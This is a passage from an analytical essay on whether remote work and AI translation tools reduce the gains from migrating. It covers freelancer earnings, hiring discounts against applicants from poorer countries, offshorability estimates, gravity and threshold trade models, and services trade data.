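The average was much higher, at $18,667, because a small group earned a great deal. The top 5% had each earned at least $90,000, so together they received at least 24% of the total, while the bottom 5% had earned $20 or less. Brinatti and colleagues point out that the average is six to nine times the yearly income per person in India, Pakistan or the Philippines, and infer that many freelancers probably live mainly on platform work. Their inference seems too optimistic, because it compares several years of earnings with one year's income and relies on an average far above what the typical freelancer earned.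 The 42% who said they were available for more than 30 hours a week may not have found that much work.

All of these people had found at least one job, but many who register never find one. In May 2024, Ahmed and colleagues looked at the profiles of 10,818 data-entry freelancers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan and found that 44% had never completed a job. They cite a 2021 ILO report that put the share between 27% and 77% on five large platforms.

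More people want remote work than there are jobs. The average data-entry job attracted 64 applicants, about a fifth of whom had completed at least three jobs. Newcomers need a track record to get hired, which they can only build by working. To measure how much a track record matters, Ahmed and colleagues created four profiles of freelancers in Pakistan, two with completed jobs and two without, and used all four to apply for each of 703 jobs. In each pair, one profile bid the full budget and the other bid 20% less.

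| Profile | Clients who replied, full bid | Clients who replied, bid 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| No completed jobs | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Completed jobs | 5.3% | 6.1% |

Newcomers who bid 20% below the full budget did as well as experienced freelancers who bid the full budget. Ahmed and colleagues calculated that a newcomer who sends ten applications a month would earn about $297 in the first year, after application fees, by always bidding the full budget, and $596 by always bidding 20% less. The larger sum is about half the average annual income in low-income countries. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that every reply leads to a job.

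Few newcomers bid below the client's budget, and 44% of those surveyed thought a low price would make clients suspect low quality. When the researchers told some of them that a particular client would not judge them by their price, the share bidding below the budget rose from 5.5% to 20.5%. The advantage of bidding low would probably shrink if most newcomers did it, because rivals' lower prices pull everyone's pay down.

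Data entry is among the lowest-paid remote work, and AI could now reduce demand for it, so these figures should not be applied to software developers. The decision rule includes a local job, but nearly half of the 481 newcomers in the experiment had no work offline. For them, even a few hours of remote work could be the best option at home, though it would hardly reduce the gain from moving.

Fees reduce the hourly rate further. The platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied took a percentage of freelancers' earnings, which the 2021 version of their paper describes as a sliding scale based on lifetime earnings. A 10% fee would lower the share of the gap the Indian programmer closes from 78% to about 67%, and raise her break-even point from 28% to 31% of full-time hours. She would also spend unpaid time looking for work. *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by Datta, Chen and colleagues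 (2023), reports that many online workers spend long hours searching for tasks without success.

A remote employee on a salary avoids most of these problems, because one employer buys all her hours. Her pay may also be closer to foreign levels. Brinatti and colleagues cite research by Jonas Hjort and others on 300,000 middle managers, whose pay varied little between countries. Those managers are a select group, but their pay suggests that remote work can pay more than freelancers earn.

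### Discounts for workers from poor countries

Applicants from poor countries are less likely to be hired even when their stated qualifications are equally good. *Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries* (Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons, 2013) examined 420,833 applications for 14,617 jobs that rich-country clients posted in January 2012 on oDesk, now Upwork. Clients hired 9.1% of the applicants from rich countries and 2.7% of those from poorer countries.

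Some of this difference came from the applicants' qualifications and the jobs they chose. Agrawal and colleagues compared people who applied for the same job and accounted for nearly everything a client could see in their profiles. Applicants from poorer countries still had only slightly more than half the odds of being hired that applicants from richer countries had. A worker facing those odds has to send nearly twice as many applications to win the same amount of work, so she sells fewer hours even if she keeps her rate.

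Language differences may not fully explain the discount, which also appeared on a Spanish-language platform where clients and freelancers presumably shared a language. JustJobs Network's *Are Online Work Platforms Creating a Frictionless Global Labor Market?* (2016) found that workers in less developed countries were 42% less likely to win contracts from clients in Spain, after accounting for their characteristics and bid price.

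Agrawal and colleagues think that clients mainly lack reliable information about applicants. A client in Ohio may not know how to judge a degree from Dhaka, but can easily understand a list of jobs completed on the platform. If so, a track record should help applicants from poorer countries most, and proportionally it did. Having completed more than four jobs raised their estimated chance of getting hired from 1.6% to 2.8%, compared with a rise from 6.7% to 8.3% for applicants from rich countries. The extra benefit was larger for fixed-price jobs than for hourly jobs, which clients could monitor through the platform. Software development was an exception, where experience helped both groups equally.

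Yet even highly experienced applicants from poorer countries were less likely to get hired than complete newcomers from rich ones. Either clients distrust these applicants in ways that a few good reviews can't overcome, or they notice differences in quality that the data don't show.

Online agencies help inexperienced freelancers get started, according to research by Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas that Agrawal and colleagues cite. An agency vouches for its members and takes a share of their pay. Applicants from poorer countries were more than twice as likely as others to belong to an agency, so they may more often give up part of their pay to get work.

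### How many online workers there are, and where they live

Datta and colleagues estimate that 154 million to 435 million people do online gig work, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The lower figure counts people registered on platforms, using data collected from websites, and excludes China. It probably includes millions who earn nothing, since many people who register never find work. According to the World Bank's *How Many Gig Workers Are There?*, the higher figure comes from a survey in 17 countries that reached only 956 online gig workers. Each represents about 455,000 people, so small errors in the survey could change the total by many millions.

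*Working Without Borders* classes 132.5 million of the 435 million as main gig workers, but the definition is loose. According to the World Bank's summary, it includes anyone who spends at least 20 hours a week on gig work and earns more than a quarter of their income from it. Many online workers are also not telemigrants. Almost three-quarters of the 545 platforms the study identified serve a single country or a few neighbouring ones, and much of the work on them probably never crosses a border. The number of people who earn most of their living from clients in richer countries must be far below 154 million, though neither estimate shows how far.

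Most freelancers who compete worldwide live in a few countries. In Brinatti and colleagues' sample, 19.8% were in India, 17.1% in the United States, 11.8% in the Philippines, 6.4% in Pakistan and 6.0% in Ukraine. More than half of the clients were American.

Counts by the Online Labour Observatory, a project of the ILO and Oxford University, give South Asia a larger share. BusinessWorld's *India Largest Supplier of Online Labour* reported an early Oxford count that put 24% of workers in India, 16% in Bangladesh and 12% in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues cite more recent Observatory figures putting over half of the world's online freelancers in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. India's share grew mainly because its workers took on more software tasks, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work*.

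The Online Labour Observatory's *Online Labour Supply* page says the project stopped collecting data in summer 2024. Later reports that use its index, such as UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025), therefore cannot show how the spread of AI since then has changed where online workers live.

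## How much work can cross borders

Remote work lowers the gain from migrating only if a person can do work that foreign clients will buy from a distance. Some economists estimate how much of this work there is by counting the occupations in a rich country that somebody abroad could do. Others start with what rich countries already spend on foreign services and estimate how fast that spending could grow. Counting occupations produces much higher estimates of how many jobs could move.

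### Jobs that could move

*How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) estimated that 22 to 29% of American jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. Blinder scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 for offshorability, based mainly on whether the worker must be at a particular place in the United States and whether the job requires face-to-face contact. Programmers and data-entry clerks scored 100, while lawyers, judges and farmers scored 25 or less. The two most offshorable of Blinder's four categories contained about 29 million jobs, or 22%. Adding a third category raised the total to 38 million, or 29%.

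The scores are Blinder's own judgements, because mechanical methods gave odd results. A database of job descriptions recorded whether a job involved communicating with outsiders, but not whether that meant an email or a meeting. The economist Lori Kletzer had inferred which occupations were tradable from how unevenly they were spread across the United States. Her method rated lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data-entry clerks 7%.

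Other estimates of the share of American jobs that could be done from abroad ranged from 11 to 38%. The lowest was low partly because it covered only occupations where firms had already begun offshoring or were planning to. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) instead used a household survey, with ratings from both workers and professional coders, and every measure came out at roughly 25%. The three preferred measures agreed only 70 to 80% of the time, so the total is more reliable than the classification of any particular job.

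Blinder's range includes factory work, which is one reason it can't be read as a count of possible telemigrants. Among the largest occupations in the two most exposed categories, about 4.1 million of 10 million jobs are in production, such as assembly, welding and packaging. A company that moves those jobs abroad needs a factory there. But Blinder also assumed no technological breakthroughs, so he treated college teaching as safe, which now looks cautious.

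In 2020 Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. This figure often appears in discussions of offshoring, but Dingel and Neiman were studying whether employees could keep doing their own jobs from home during the pandemic. Blinder studied whether somebody in another country could take the job over, which also depends on whether enough people abroad have the skills and how well they can replace the current worker.

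Baldwin and Dingel show that the second condition is hard to meet in many jobs that people can do from home. These jobs tend to require better English, more persuasion and a finer sense of how other people react than jobs that can't be done from home. Public relations specialists, for example, can work from home, but their job scores 4.96 on a five-point scale for the importance of English, so a specialist in Hanoi can't easily replace one in Seattle. A mathematical technician would be easier to replace because the job involves little persuasion.

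### What happened to Blinder's jobs

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's scores to American census data for 414 occupations. In the decade after Blinder's scoring, the occupations with high scores grew no more slowly than the others. But working from home had increased most in the occupations that Blinder scored highest. The share of all workers who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017.

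Ozimek concluded that firms hired remote workers in the United States instead of abroad, but the evidence is indirect. The census shows who works at home but not how far away the employer is, so many of these people may have lived a short drive from the office. An occupation can also grow while part of it moves overseas. If American demand for software doubles and Indian programmers do half of the extra work, the number of American programmers still rises by 50%. The data also stop before the pandemic, and Ozimek was working for Upwork, which had an interest in calming fears about remote hiring.

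The result is still strong evidence against large job losses in the first ten years. Blinder did not forecast how many jobs would leave, but he expected that far fewer would leave than could.

Philippe Pochet argues in Social Europe that a credible threat to move work abroad could weaken pay and conditions in rich countries, even if the jobs stay. In the decision rule, lower pay would reduce what a migrant in one of these occupations earns after moving.

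### Reading trade as a wage bill

Baldwin and Dingel start from trade statistics rather than lists of occupations. When an American firm pays someone in India for accounting or design, the payment counts as an American import of services. If the whole payment goes to the worker, dividing total service imports by a typical worker's annual pay gives the number of workers abroad who supply them.

Baldwin and Dingel estimate how many foreign workers supply the United States with "other business services", a category that covers law, accounting, consulting, advertising, research and engineering. They divide the value of US imports from each country by a worker's annual pay there. In 2019 the United States bought $11.13 billion of these services from India. They assume that Indian workers earn $2.34 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year, for annual pay of $4,680, which gives 2.38 million workers.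 For Brazil, $3.19 billion at $3.96 an hour gives 0.40 million.

To predict how these numbers would grow, they use a gravity model, an equation that predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and the barriers between them. Their version is:

V = τ^(1 − σ) × Y × E / (Ω × P^(1 − σ))

V is what clients in one country, say the United States, pay remote workers in another, say India. Y is the total income of India's remote workers, and E is American spending on all work of this kind. The trade cost τ is the amount of work a client must pay for to receive one useful unit, so τ = 1.5 means that a third of the work is lost to delays and misunderstandings. σ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily clients switch between workers from different countries. Ω reflects India's access to all its export markets. P is the general price level American clients face, including the prices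 of India's competitors.

The equation follows from three steps. First, clients divide their spending among countries according to price. Second, the price of Indian work is the Indian wage multiplied by the hours a task takes and by the trade cost. Third, the total earnings of India's remote workers must equal what all their clients pay them, which determines their wage.

Because σ is greater than 1, a higher trade cost, τ, reduces trade. If σ is 4 and nothing else changes, cutting τ by 10% raises exports by 37%, whether they start at $1 billion or $100 billion. A country that exports little therefore gains little in dollars, and there is no threshold at which trade suddenly surges.

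Nobody can observe τ directly, so Baldwin and Dingel use physical distance as a proxy. In data for the G20 economies from 2005 to 2019, trade in other business services was about 0.707% lower for each 1% increase in distance. This relationship hardly weakened over the period, despite the spread of broadband and video calls. Baldwin and Dingel then suppose that technology cuts the distance between two countries by a quarter, which would put Bangalore about as far from California as Taipei is.

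Multiplying 25% by 0.707 gives an increase in trade of about 18%, the figure they use. This shortcut is accurate only for small changes. The exact calculation is 0.75 to the power of −0.707, which is about 1.23, an increase of about 23%.

| Country selling to the US | US imports, 2019 | Assumed hourly pay | Implied workers | Added workers at 18% | Added workers at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $11.13 billion | $2.34 | 2,380,000 | 420,000 | 540,000 |
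| Brazil | $3.19 billion | $3.96 | 400,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| China | $8.85 billion | $12.45 | 360,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Canada | $11.37 billion | $30.00 | 190,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The correction doesn't change the conclusion, since 540,000 jobs is about 0.1% of India's labour force of roughly half a billion. Sales to the European Union would add another 690,000 Indian jobs by the shortcut. The estimate depends more on the choice of countries than on the arithmetic. In a sample of EU and OECD members, which leaves out India, the distance effect is −1.219, and the same cut in distance would raise trade by 42%. That would still add only about a million Indian jobs serving American clients.

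### How solid the starting number is

The figure of 2.38 million workers is very uncertain. It assumes that all the money goes on wages, although some must pay for offices, equipment and profit, and that exporters pay ordinary Indian wages. If they paid $10 an hour, the same imports would support only about 560,000 people.

At $2.34 an hour, someone in India serving American clients earns about the same as other skilled workers there, so the job does little to reduce the gain from migrating. Many of these workers are probably employed by Indian outsourcing firms, and their jobs count as local under the decision rule. There would then be fewer of the better-paid jobs that could keep people at home.

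Leaving out software, however, lowers Baldwin and Dingel's count. Their trade data put software in a separate category with telecommunications, so the count omits much of the work for which India is best known. Using a broader measure, the World Trade Organization estimates in its *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) that India exported $328 billion of digitally delivered services to all countries in 2025. If half of that went on pay averaging $15,000 a year (both figures are assumptions), it would support about 11 million workers, or roughly 2% of India's labour force.

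A 23% increase would add about 2.5 million people to the 11 million in such jobs, but most Indians would still not have one. This is consistent with Baldwin and Dingel's claim that remote work won't transform India's development. Remote work could still affect migration a good deal, because the people who get these jobs are often the engineers and accountants whom rich countries also admit.

### A model with a threshold

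Baldwin and Dingel doubt that their first model could show a sudden change, because its equation rules one out, so they build a second one based on a standard account of trade between a rich and a poor country. In this model, each country can perform many service tasks. Workers in the rich country are more productive at all of them, but their advantage varies by task. Clients buy each task from whichever country is cheaper once trade costs are included.

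Suppose that workers earn $20 an hour in a rich country and $4 in a poor one, and that each of 100 tasks takes a rich-country worker one hour. For 90 of those tasks, a worker in the poor country needs three hours, so the labour costs $12. If distance doubles that cost to $24, a client in the rich country is better off hiring locally for $20. If better technology then reduces the multiplier from 2 to 1.6, the cost from abroad falls to $19.20, and all 90 tasks become cheaper there at once.

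The other ten tasks are more sophisticated, and each takes a worker in the poor country between 4 and 13 hours. The rich country exports the hardest of these. The table compares this case with one in which the hours are spread evenly from 1 to 13. Wages are fixed in both cases.

| Hours needed in the poor country | Tasks the poor country exports, before and after | Tasks the rich country exports, before and after |
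|---|---|---|
| 3 hours for 90 tasks, 4 to 13 for the other ten | 0, then 90 | 3, then 5 |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 13 | 13, then 18 | 25, then 42 |

Baldwin and Dingel call the first pattern a hockey stick because a graph of relative productivity has a long flat handle and a short blade. A modest fall in costs produces a large and lopsided change in trade under this pattern, whereas both countries export somewhat more if relative productivity is evenly spread.

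In the full model, pay in the rich country falls relative to pay in the poor one as work moves, so fewer tasks move than if wages were fixed. Even people who never work remotely would then gain less by migrating.

### What each model needs

The gravity model holds if a given percentage cut in costs always has the same percentage effect on trade. Baldwin and Dingel have some evidence against this. In their G20 data, the weaker distance effect comes from pairs of nearby countries, which suggests that the effect isn't constant. The model also requires costs to fall gradually, but exports can still grow quickly for other reasons, such as a larger supply of skilled workers. India's and China's exports of other business services each grew by 12% a year between 2005 and 2019, fast enough to double in about six years.

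The threshold model requires more conditions to hold. Relative productivity has to be nearly the same across most office tasks. Baldwin and Dingel hypothesize that this could happen because most services improve slowly, which gives poorer countries time to learn the methods, while rich countries keep pulling ahead in a few fast-moving fields. They have not measured this. Trade in goods also has to keep wages in the poor country high enough that it cannot yet export any services. Finally, costs have to be close to the threshold, or a modest cut will have no effect.

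Their example also applies one trade cost to every service task. In practice these costs vary widely between tasks, which may be why the American clients in Brinatti and colleagues' data bought nearly all their technical support abroad but much less of their legal work. If each occupation has its own threshold, work would move in steps over many years, and the total might grow almost as steadily as in the gravity model.

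### Trade since 2019

The gravity model predicts that cheaper communication will raise the exports of rich and poor countries by similar percentages, while the threshold model predicts that exports from low-wage countries will suddenly start growing faster than those from rich countries.

Total services trade is a poor measure of telemigration because it includes freight and tourism. In October 2026 the WTO cut its forecast for that year's growth in services trade from 4.8% to 3.3% because war in the Middle East had disrupted transport and travel, according to Jiao (2026) in *世贸组织上调2026年全球货物贸易增长预期*. Services delivered over computer networks are closer to telemigration. Exports of these services reached $5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10% in a year, according to the WTO. They grew by an average of 8.1% a year from 2005 to 2022, according to Nair (2023) in *Exports of digitally delivered services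 surged to $3.8tn in 2022, WTO says*. All these values are in current dollars, so inflation and exchange rates may explain some of the difference between 8.1% and 10%.

| Exporter | Digitally delivered exports, 2025 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| World | $5,259 billion | 10% |
| United States | $815 billion | 10% |
| United Kingdom | $552 billion | 13% |
| India | $328 billion | 18% |
| China | $245 billion | 11% |
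| Brazil | $32 billion | 10% |
| Philippines | $24 billion | 6% |

Developing economies' share of the world's exports of digitally deliverable services has barely changed since 2023. Their exports first passed $1 trillion that year, when the world total was $4.5 trillion, according to *Developing economies surpass $1 trillion mark in digitally deliverable services exports*, from the United Nations trade agency, UNCTAD. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* puts growth in 2025 at 10% for developing economies and 9% for developed ones. Developing economies exported $1.3 trillion that year, a little under a quarter of the total. These figures cover all services that firms could deliver online, whether or not they did. They include banking, insurance and payments for patents, which employ few telemigrants.

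India is the exception, as its exports grew by about $50 billion in 2025, twice the Philippines' total. Axis Bank's *Services exports resilient despite tourism drag* dates the upswing in India's services exports to June 2020, after nearly a decade of stagnation. The timing points to the pandemic rather than to generative AI, which few firms used before late 2022. The threshold model predicts a sudden change like this, but the break is less sharp than it seems, because business services had been growing by 12% a year long before 2020. Axis Bank also finds that global capability centres, the offices that multinationals own and staff in India, are growing faster than Indian IT firms.

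The Philippines' growth of 6% was below the world average, even though its excellent English, low wages and large outsourcing industry make it an obvious place for a threshold effect to appear. Latin America's exports of telecommunications and computer services rose by 16.3% in 2025, the fastest of any region in UNCTAD's figures, but Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa together sold only $34 billion of these services, 2.5% of the world total. Brazil buys more digitally delivered services than it sells, $48 billion against $32 billion.

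American imports of other business services, the category Baldwin and Dingel used, allow a closer test. The quarterly figures in *Imports of Services*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, add up to $114.4 billion in 2019 and $177.2 billion in 2025. This 55% increase is more than twice what the gravity model predicted for a 25% cut in distance. Imports grew 7.6% a year over this period, compared with 5.3% from 2013 to 2019. However, American consumer prices rose about a quarter in the later period and about a tenth in the earlier one. Roughly adjusted for inflation, imports grew around 3.5% a year in both periods, with no sign of a pandemic boom.

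Growth in these imports has also slowed, from 12% in 2024 to 5% in 2025 and 3% in the first half of 2026 compared with the first half of 2025.

American imports of all services from India again grew faster than the total, rising 16.9% in 2025 to $48.7 billion (Opportimes, 2026). Services trade between the two countries is nearly balanced. However, the main American import is business and IT services, while the main export is travel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Trade Relations*. Trade in office work alone therefore looks more like the threshold model than the overall balance suggests.

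The United States still sells more office work to the rest of the world than it buys. In 2024 it exported $172.3 billion of professional, technical and related services and imported $99.9 billion, according to the US International Trade Commission's *U.S. Cross-Border Services Trade*. European exporters are also adopting new technology quickly. An experimental WTO estimate puts the EU's exports of services produced with the help of AI at more than $525 billion in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022. If AI makes rich-country exporters more productive too, the flat handle that the threshold model relies on could begin to slope.

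The trade data therefore fit the gravity model better, although India's exports have grown faster than the model's cost cuts alone would explain. Slow growth doesn't rule out the threshold model, because in that model exports barely grow until costs fall to the threshold. But English-speaking, low-wage countries should reach the threshold first, and so far only India's growth resembles that model.

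## What AI translation and speech tools change

India and the Philippines sell office work to American clients in English. A programmer in Brazil or Vietnam may be just as skilled but lose the job because the client wants someone who can follow a phone call in English. AI can now translate documents and conversations, change a speaker's accent and polish a job application. These tools make remote work easier to get for people who speak little English. They also make it easier to live abroad, so they could either raise or lower the gain from moving.

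### How good the tools are

Text translation is the most advanced of these tools. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report that the standard tests no longer separate strong systems, so they collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems get wrong. One is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Three leading systems translated it into Czech with a word for female nurses. Because the contributors looked for failures, the collection doesn't show how often ordinary translations go wrong. But Zouhar and colleagues suspect that one serious mistake can destroy a user's trust. A client who can't read Portuguese, for example, has little chance of spotting such a mistake in time.

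Live speech is harder to translate than text. Most commercial systems turn speech into text and then translate the text, so a misheard word carries into the translation. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, tested five commercial systems in February 2026 against 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the better interpreters. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, no system came close to those interpreters. Interpreters under pressure dropped details but preserved the argument, while the systems more often distorted or lost the meaning.

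A call with a client is much more like the interview than the speech. Ding's recordings were also fairly easy, with standard accents, little jargon and speech slowed by 10%. Two engineers arguing about a database would probably be harder for the systems. The interpreters had no chance to prepare, but newer versions of the products may have caught up somewhat.

Ding did not score delay, which matters a lot in conversation. According to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), an interpreter who starts too early makes mistakes for lack of context, and one who waits too long forgets things and has to rush to catch up. Software also lacks context if it starts too early, because some languages put the verb at the end of the sentence. If each side of a call waits three seconds for the translation, every question and answer takes six seconds longer. Remote workers can avoid this delay by writing instead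 of talking, and many already do most of their work through messages and documents.

Translation is also much worse in some languages than in others. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, asked people to rate translations from English into two West African languages on a five-point scale. Hausa scored 4.0 to 4.5 and Fongbe 1.0 to 2.2. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 14 African languages and finds that models do worse at translating into them than at other tasks, such as reading comprehension. Results were best for Swahili and poor for Yoruba and Wolof. Poor translation may matter less for office work than these results suggest, because graduates in Benin, where most Fongbe speakers live, usually work in French. It mostly excludes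 people with little schooling, who have few remote jobs open to them anyway.

Accent conversion software, aimed mainly at call centres, changes an agent's pronunciation during a call but keeps the agent's voice. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) describe their model in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* as the first that can do this on a continuous stream of speech.

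Converting an accent can make speech harder to understand. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate, the share of words that a speech-recognition program gets wrong. The method in *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data* (2025) weakened every accent it was tried on, but raised the error rate above that of the original speech. It also performed less well on Hindi accents, which matters because India has a large call-centre industry. *SpeechAccentLLM* (2025) reports an error rate of 9.1%, compared with 14.4% for an earlier model. *AccentCanvas* (2026) matched the requested accent better than rival systems did, but its speech still led to more recognition errors. An American customer might therefore hear a familiar accent but catch fewer of the words. Researchers can't tell from laboratory measures whether customers buy more or complain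 less, and a new accent can't make up for an agent's lack of knowledge about, for example, American health insurance.

### Effects on trade and on translators

The best evidence that machine translation increases trade comes from an older generation of the technology. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) studied eBay's introduction of a new translation system, mainly between English and Spanish. eBay introduced it for only some language pairs, so they could compare the change in American sales to Spanish-speaking Latin America with changes in trade that the system did not affect. They first estimated that the system raised these exports by 17.5%, then lowered the estimate to 10.9% in the journal version. The effect also varied across sales as one would expect if translation had become easier.

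MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch* compares the 10.9% increase to "making the world 26 percent smaller" for the goods in the study. Baldwin and Dingel assumed almost the same cut in distance for office work and expected it to raise trade by about 18%. It is unclear which percentage to apply to remote work, because distance seems to matter less on eBay than in business services. A client and a designer also have to understand each other for weeks, whereas a buyer in Mexico needs to understand the description of a camera only once. Today's systems are also far better than the one eBay introduced.

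Machine translation has had a visible effect on jobs in rich countries. Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) examined 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its translation service as an app in 2010. Translator employment grew less where people adopted Google Translate more. Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, counting jobs that were never created rather than layoffs. Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ from other places in many ways, but the result held in an instrumental-variable analysis, which isolates differences in adoption unrelated to local demand for translators.

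Translators' pay began to slip relative to the average at about the time Google Translate took off, and more recently their number has begun to fall, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found from job advertisements that demand for workers who spoke Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese grew more slowly in areas with heavy use of machine translation. Some migrants earn more by speaking their first language to customers, and they lose part of that advantage. The slowdown was smaller in IT and engineering, which Frey takes to mean that technical jobs still need people who can handle subtle conversations. If so, translation may help least in software, the field that offers the most remote work.

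### Job applications written by AI

Poor writing makes freelancers less likely to be hired. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen and Munyikwa, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, some of whom were randomly offered software that pointed out common errors and suggested corrections. Jobseekers who received the offer made fewer spelling and grammar mistakes in their résumés, and employers hired more of them. People who wrote badly to begin with improved the most, which suggests that freelancers working in a second language would benefit. But some of those hired may have displaced applicants without the software, and that advantage disappears once everyone has it.

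AI that writes the whole application has a different effect. A letter that discussed the details of the job used to help clients identify good freelancers, because it took time to write and good freelancers were more willing to spend that time. Economists call such a letter a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much this signal was worth on Freelancer.com, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each application on nine points, such as whether the writer had read the job description and avoided stock phrases.

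Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, an application that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. After AI writing tools spread, clients were willing to pay far less extra for a freelancer with a well-tailored application. This was reasonable, because among the freelancers they hired, those with better applications were no longer more likely to finish the job.

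| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications from people never hired before | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Filled jobs that went to the lowest bidder | 23.7% | 16.4% |

Each application takes about a quarter less time than before, but freelancers need 2.2 times as many to win a job. On these averages, they spend roughly 60% more time applying for each job they get (1.08 minutes ÷ 0.45 = 2.4 minutes, up from 1.47, for every application they once needed). AI may not have caused all of this, since layoffs in the technology industry could also have sent more people to the site.

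To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, then removed written applications from the model. Clients then hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Able freelancers tend to charge more, so they lose work when clients have little besides price to judge by. Ratings and work histories did not make up for the missing applications, because everything else clients could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

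These last results come from a simulation, and the real market did not fully match it. The share of jobs going to the lowest bidder fell after ChatGPT's release, although this may only reflect the larger number of bidders. If the model is broadly right, a skilled newcomer in Lahore or São Paulo now writes better English but has more trouble proving her skill, so she sells fewer hours of work. Skilled people are also the most likely to qualify for a work visa, so the tools could increase what some of them gain by moving.

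### If translation worked as well as a shared language

Baldwin and Dingel's trade data give a rough idea of how many remote jobs translation could create. In the equation that they estimated for the G20 economies, a shared language has a coefficient of 0.396 for other business services, the category closest to telemigration. The equation explains the logarithm of trade, so the coefficient converts to a percentage as follows:

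e^0.396 − 1 ≈ 0.49

Two countries with a common language therefore trade about 49% more of these services than otherwise similar countries without one. Suppose AI translation gave Brazil the full benefit of sharing a language with the United States. By Baldwin and Dingel's count, about 400,000 people in Brazil sold these services to American clients in 2019. A 49% increase would add about 190,000, less than 0.2% of Brazil's labour force of over 100 million.

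The result depends heavily on the estimated effect of a shared language on trade. In Baldwin and Dingel's sample of EU and OECD countries, the coefficient is only 0.197, which corresponds to 22% more trade. For IT services in that sample, it is zero, perhaps because programmers across Europe already work in English. The eBay result gives a third possibility.

| Assumed effect of translation | More trade | Added jobs, Brazil | Added jobs, China |
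|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a shared language (G20 estimate) | 49% | 190,000 | 170,000 |
| Same as a shared language (EU and OECD estimate) | 22% | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Same as eBay's translation system | 10.9% | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The top row is close to the most that one could expect from translation alone. Countries that share a language often share television, textbooks and family ties too, and software supplies none of these. The equation accounts separately for colonial history and legal systems, but not for everything else that comes with a language. Live translation is still slower and less reliable than talking directly. Many of the Brazilians who already work for American clients presumably speak good English, so translation has to bring in new people, who may be harder to match with clients. (The calculation would be too low if cheaper translation pushed trade past a threshold of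 the kind in Baldwin and Dingel's second model.)

It also leaves out competition. Brazil, China, Vietnam and Turkey would all get the same tools at the same time. Suppose American clients spend $100 on foreign remote workers, $60 of it in English-speaking countries and $40 elsewhere. If the tools make the second group 49% more attractive but clients still spend only $100, each group ends up with about $50. The second group would sell about 24% more instead of 49%, and the English-speaking countries would lose a sixth of their sales. They would lose less if clients spent more overall or moved work from Americans to foreigners.

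English-speaking exporters such as India, the Philippines and South Africa gain nothing directly in the American market, because their workers could already talk to clients. A developer in Johannesburg would face new rivals in São Paulo and Hanoi, and her rate or her hours might fall. Translation could offset some of that loss by letting her work for clients in Germany or Japan.

### Translation also makes it easier to move

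People who don't speak the language of a rich country are less likely to move there. Adserà and Pytliková (2015), in *The role of language in shaping international migration*, collected yearly figures on migration from 223 countries and territories to 30 OECD countries between 1980 and 2010. They scored each pair of countries from 0 to 1 by how many branches of the language family tree their languages share. Unrelated languages score 0, distantly related Indo-European languages score 0.1, Danish and Swedish score 0.7, and a common language scores 1.

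Migration between countries with the same language was about 20% higher than between countries with unrelated languages, after accounting for income, distance, unemployment and the number of earlier migrants from the same place. A country would have to be about 12% richer to attract the same number of extra migrants. Language mattered less for moves to English-speaking countries, probably because so many people learn some English at school. Translation tools might therefore increase migration to Germany or Japan more than migration to the United States.

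The 20% could be too low. In versions of the equation that left out earlier migrants, the coefficient on language was about 0.73, which implies roughly twice as much migration between countries that share a language. Some of those earlier migrants presumably chose the country for its language and then helped others to follow. But Adserà and Pytliková also found that language mattered less where a large community speaking the migrant's language already existed. Newcomers with relatives and neighbours who can translate for them would gain little from an app.

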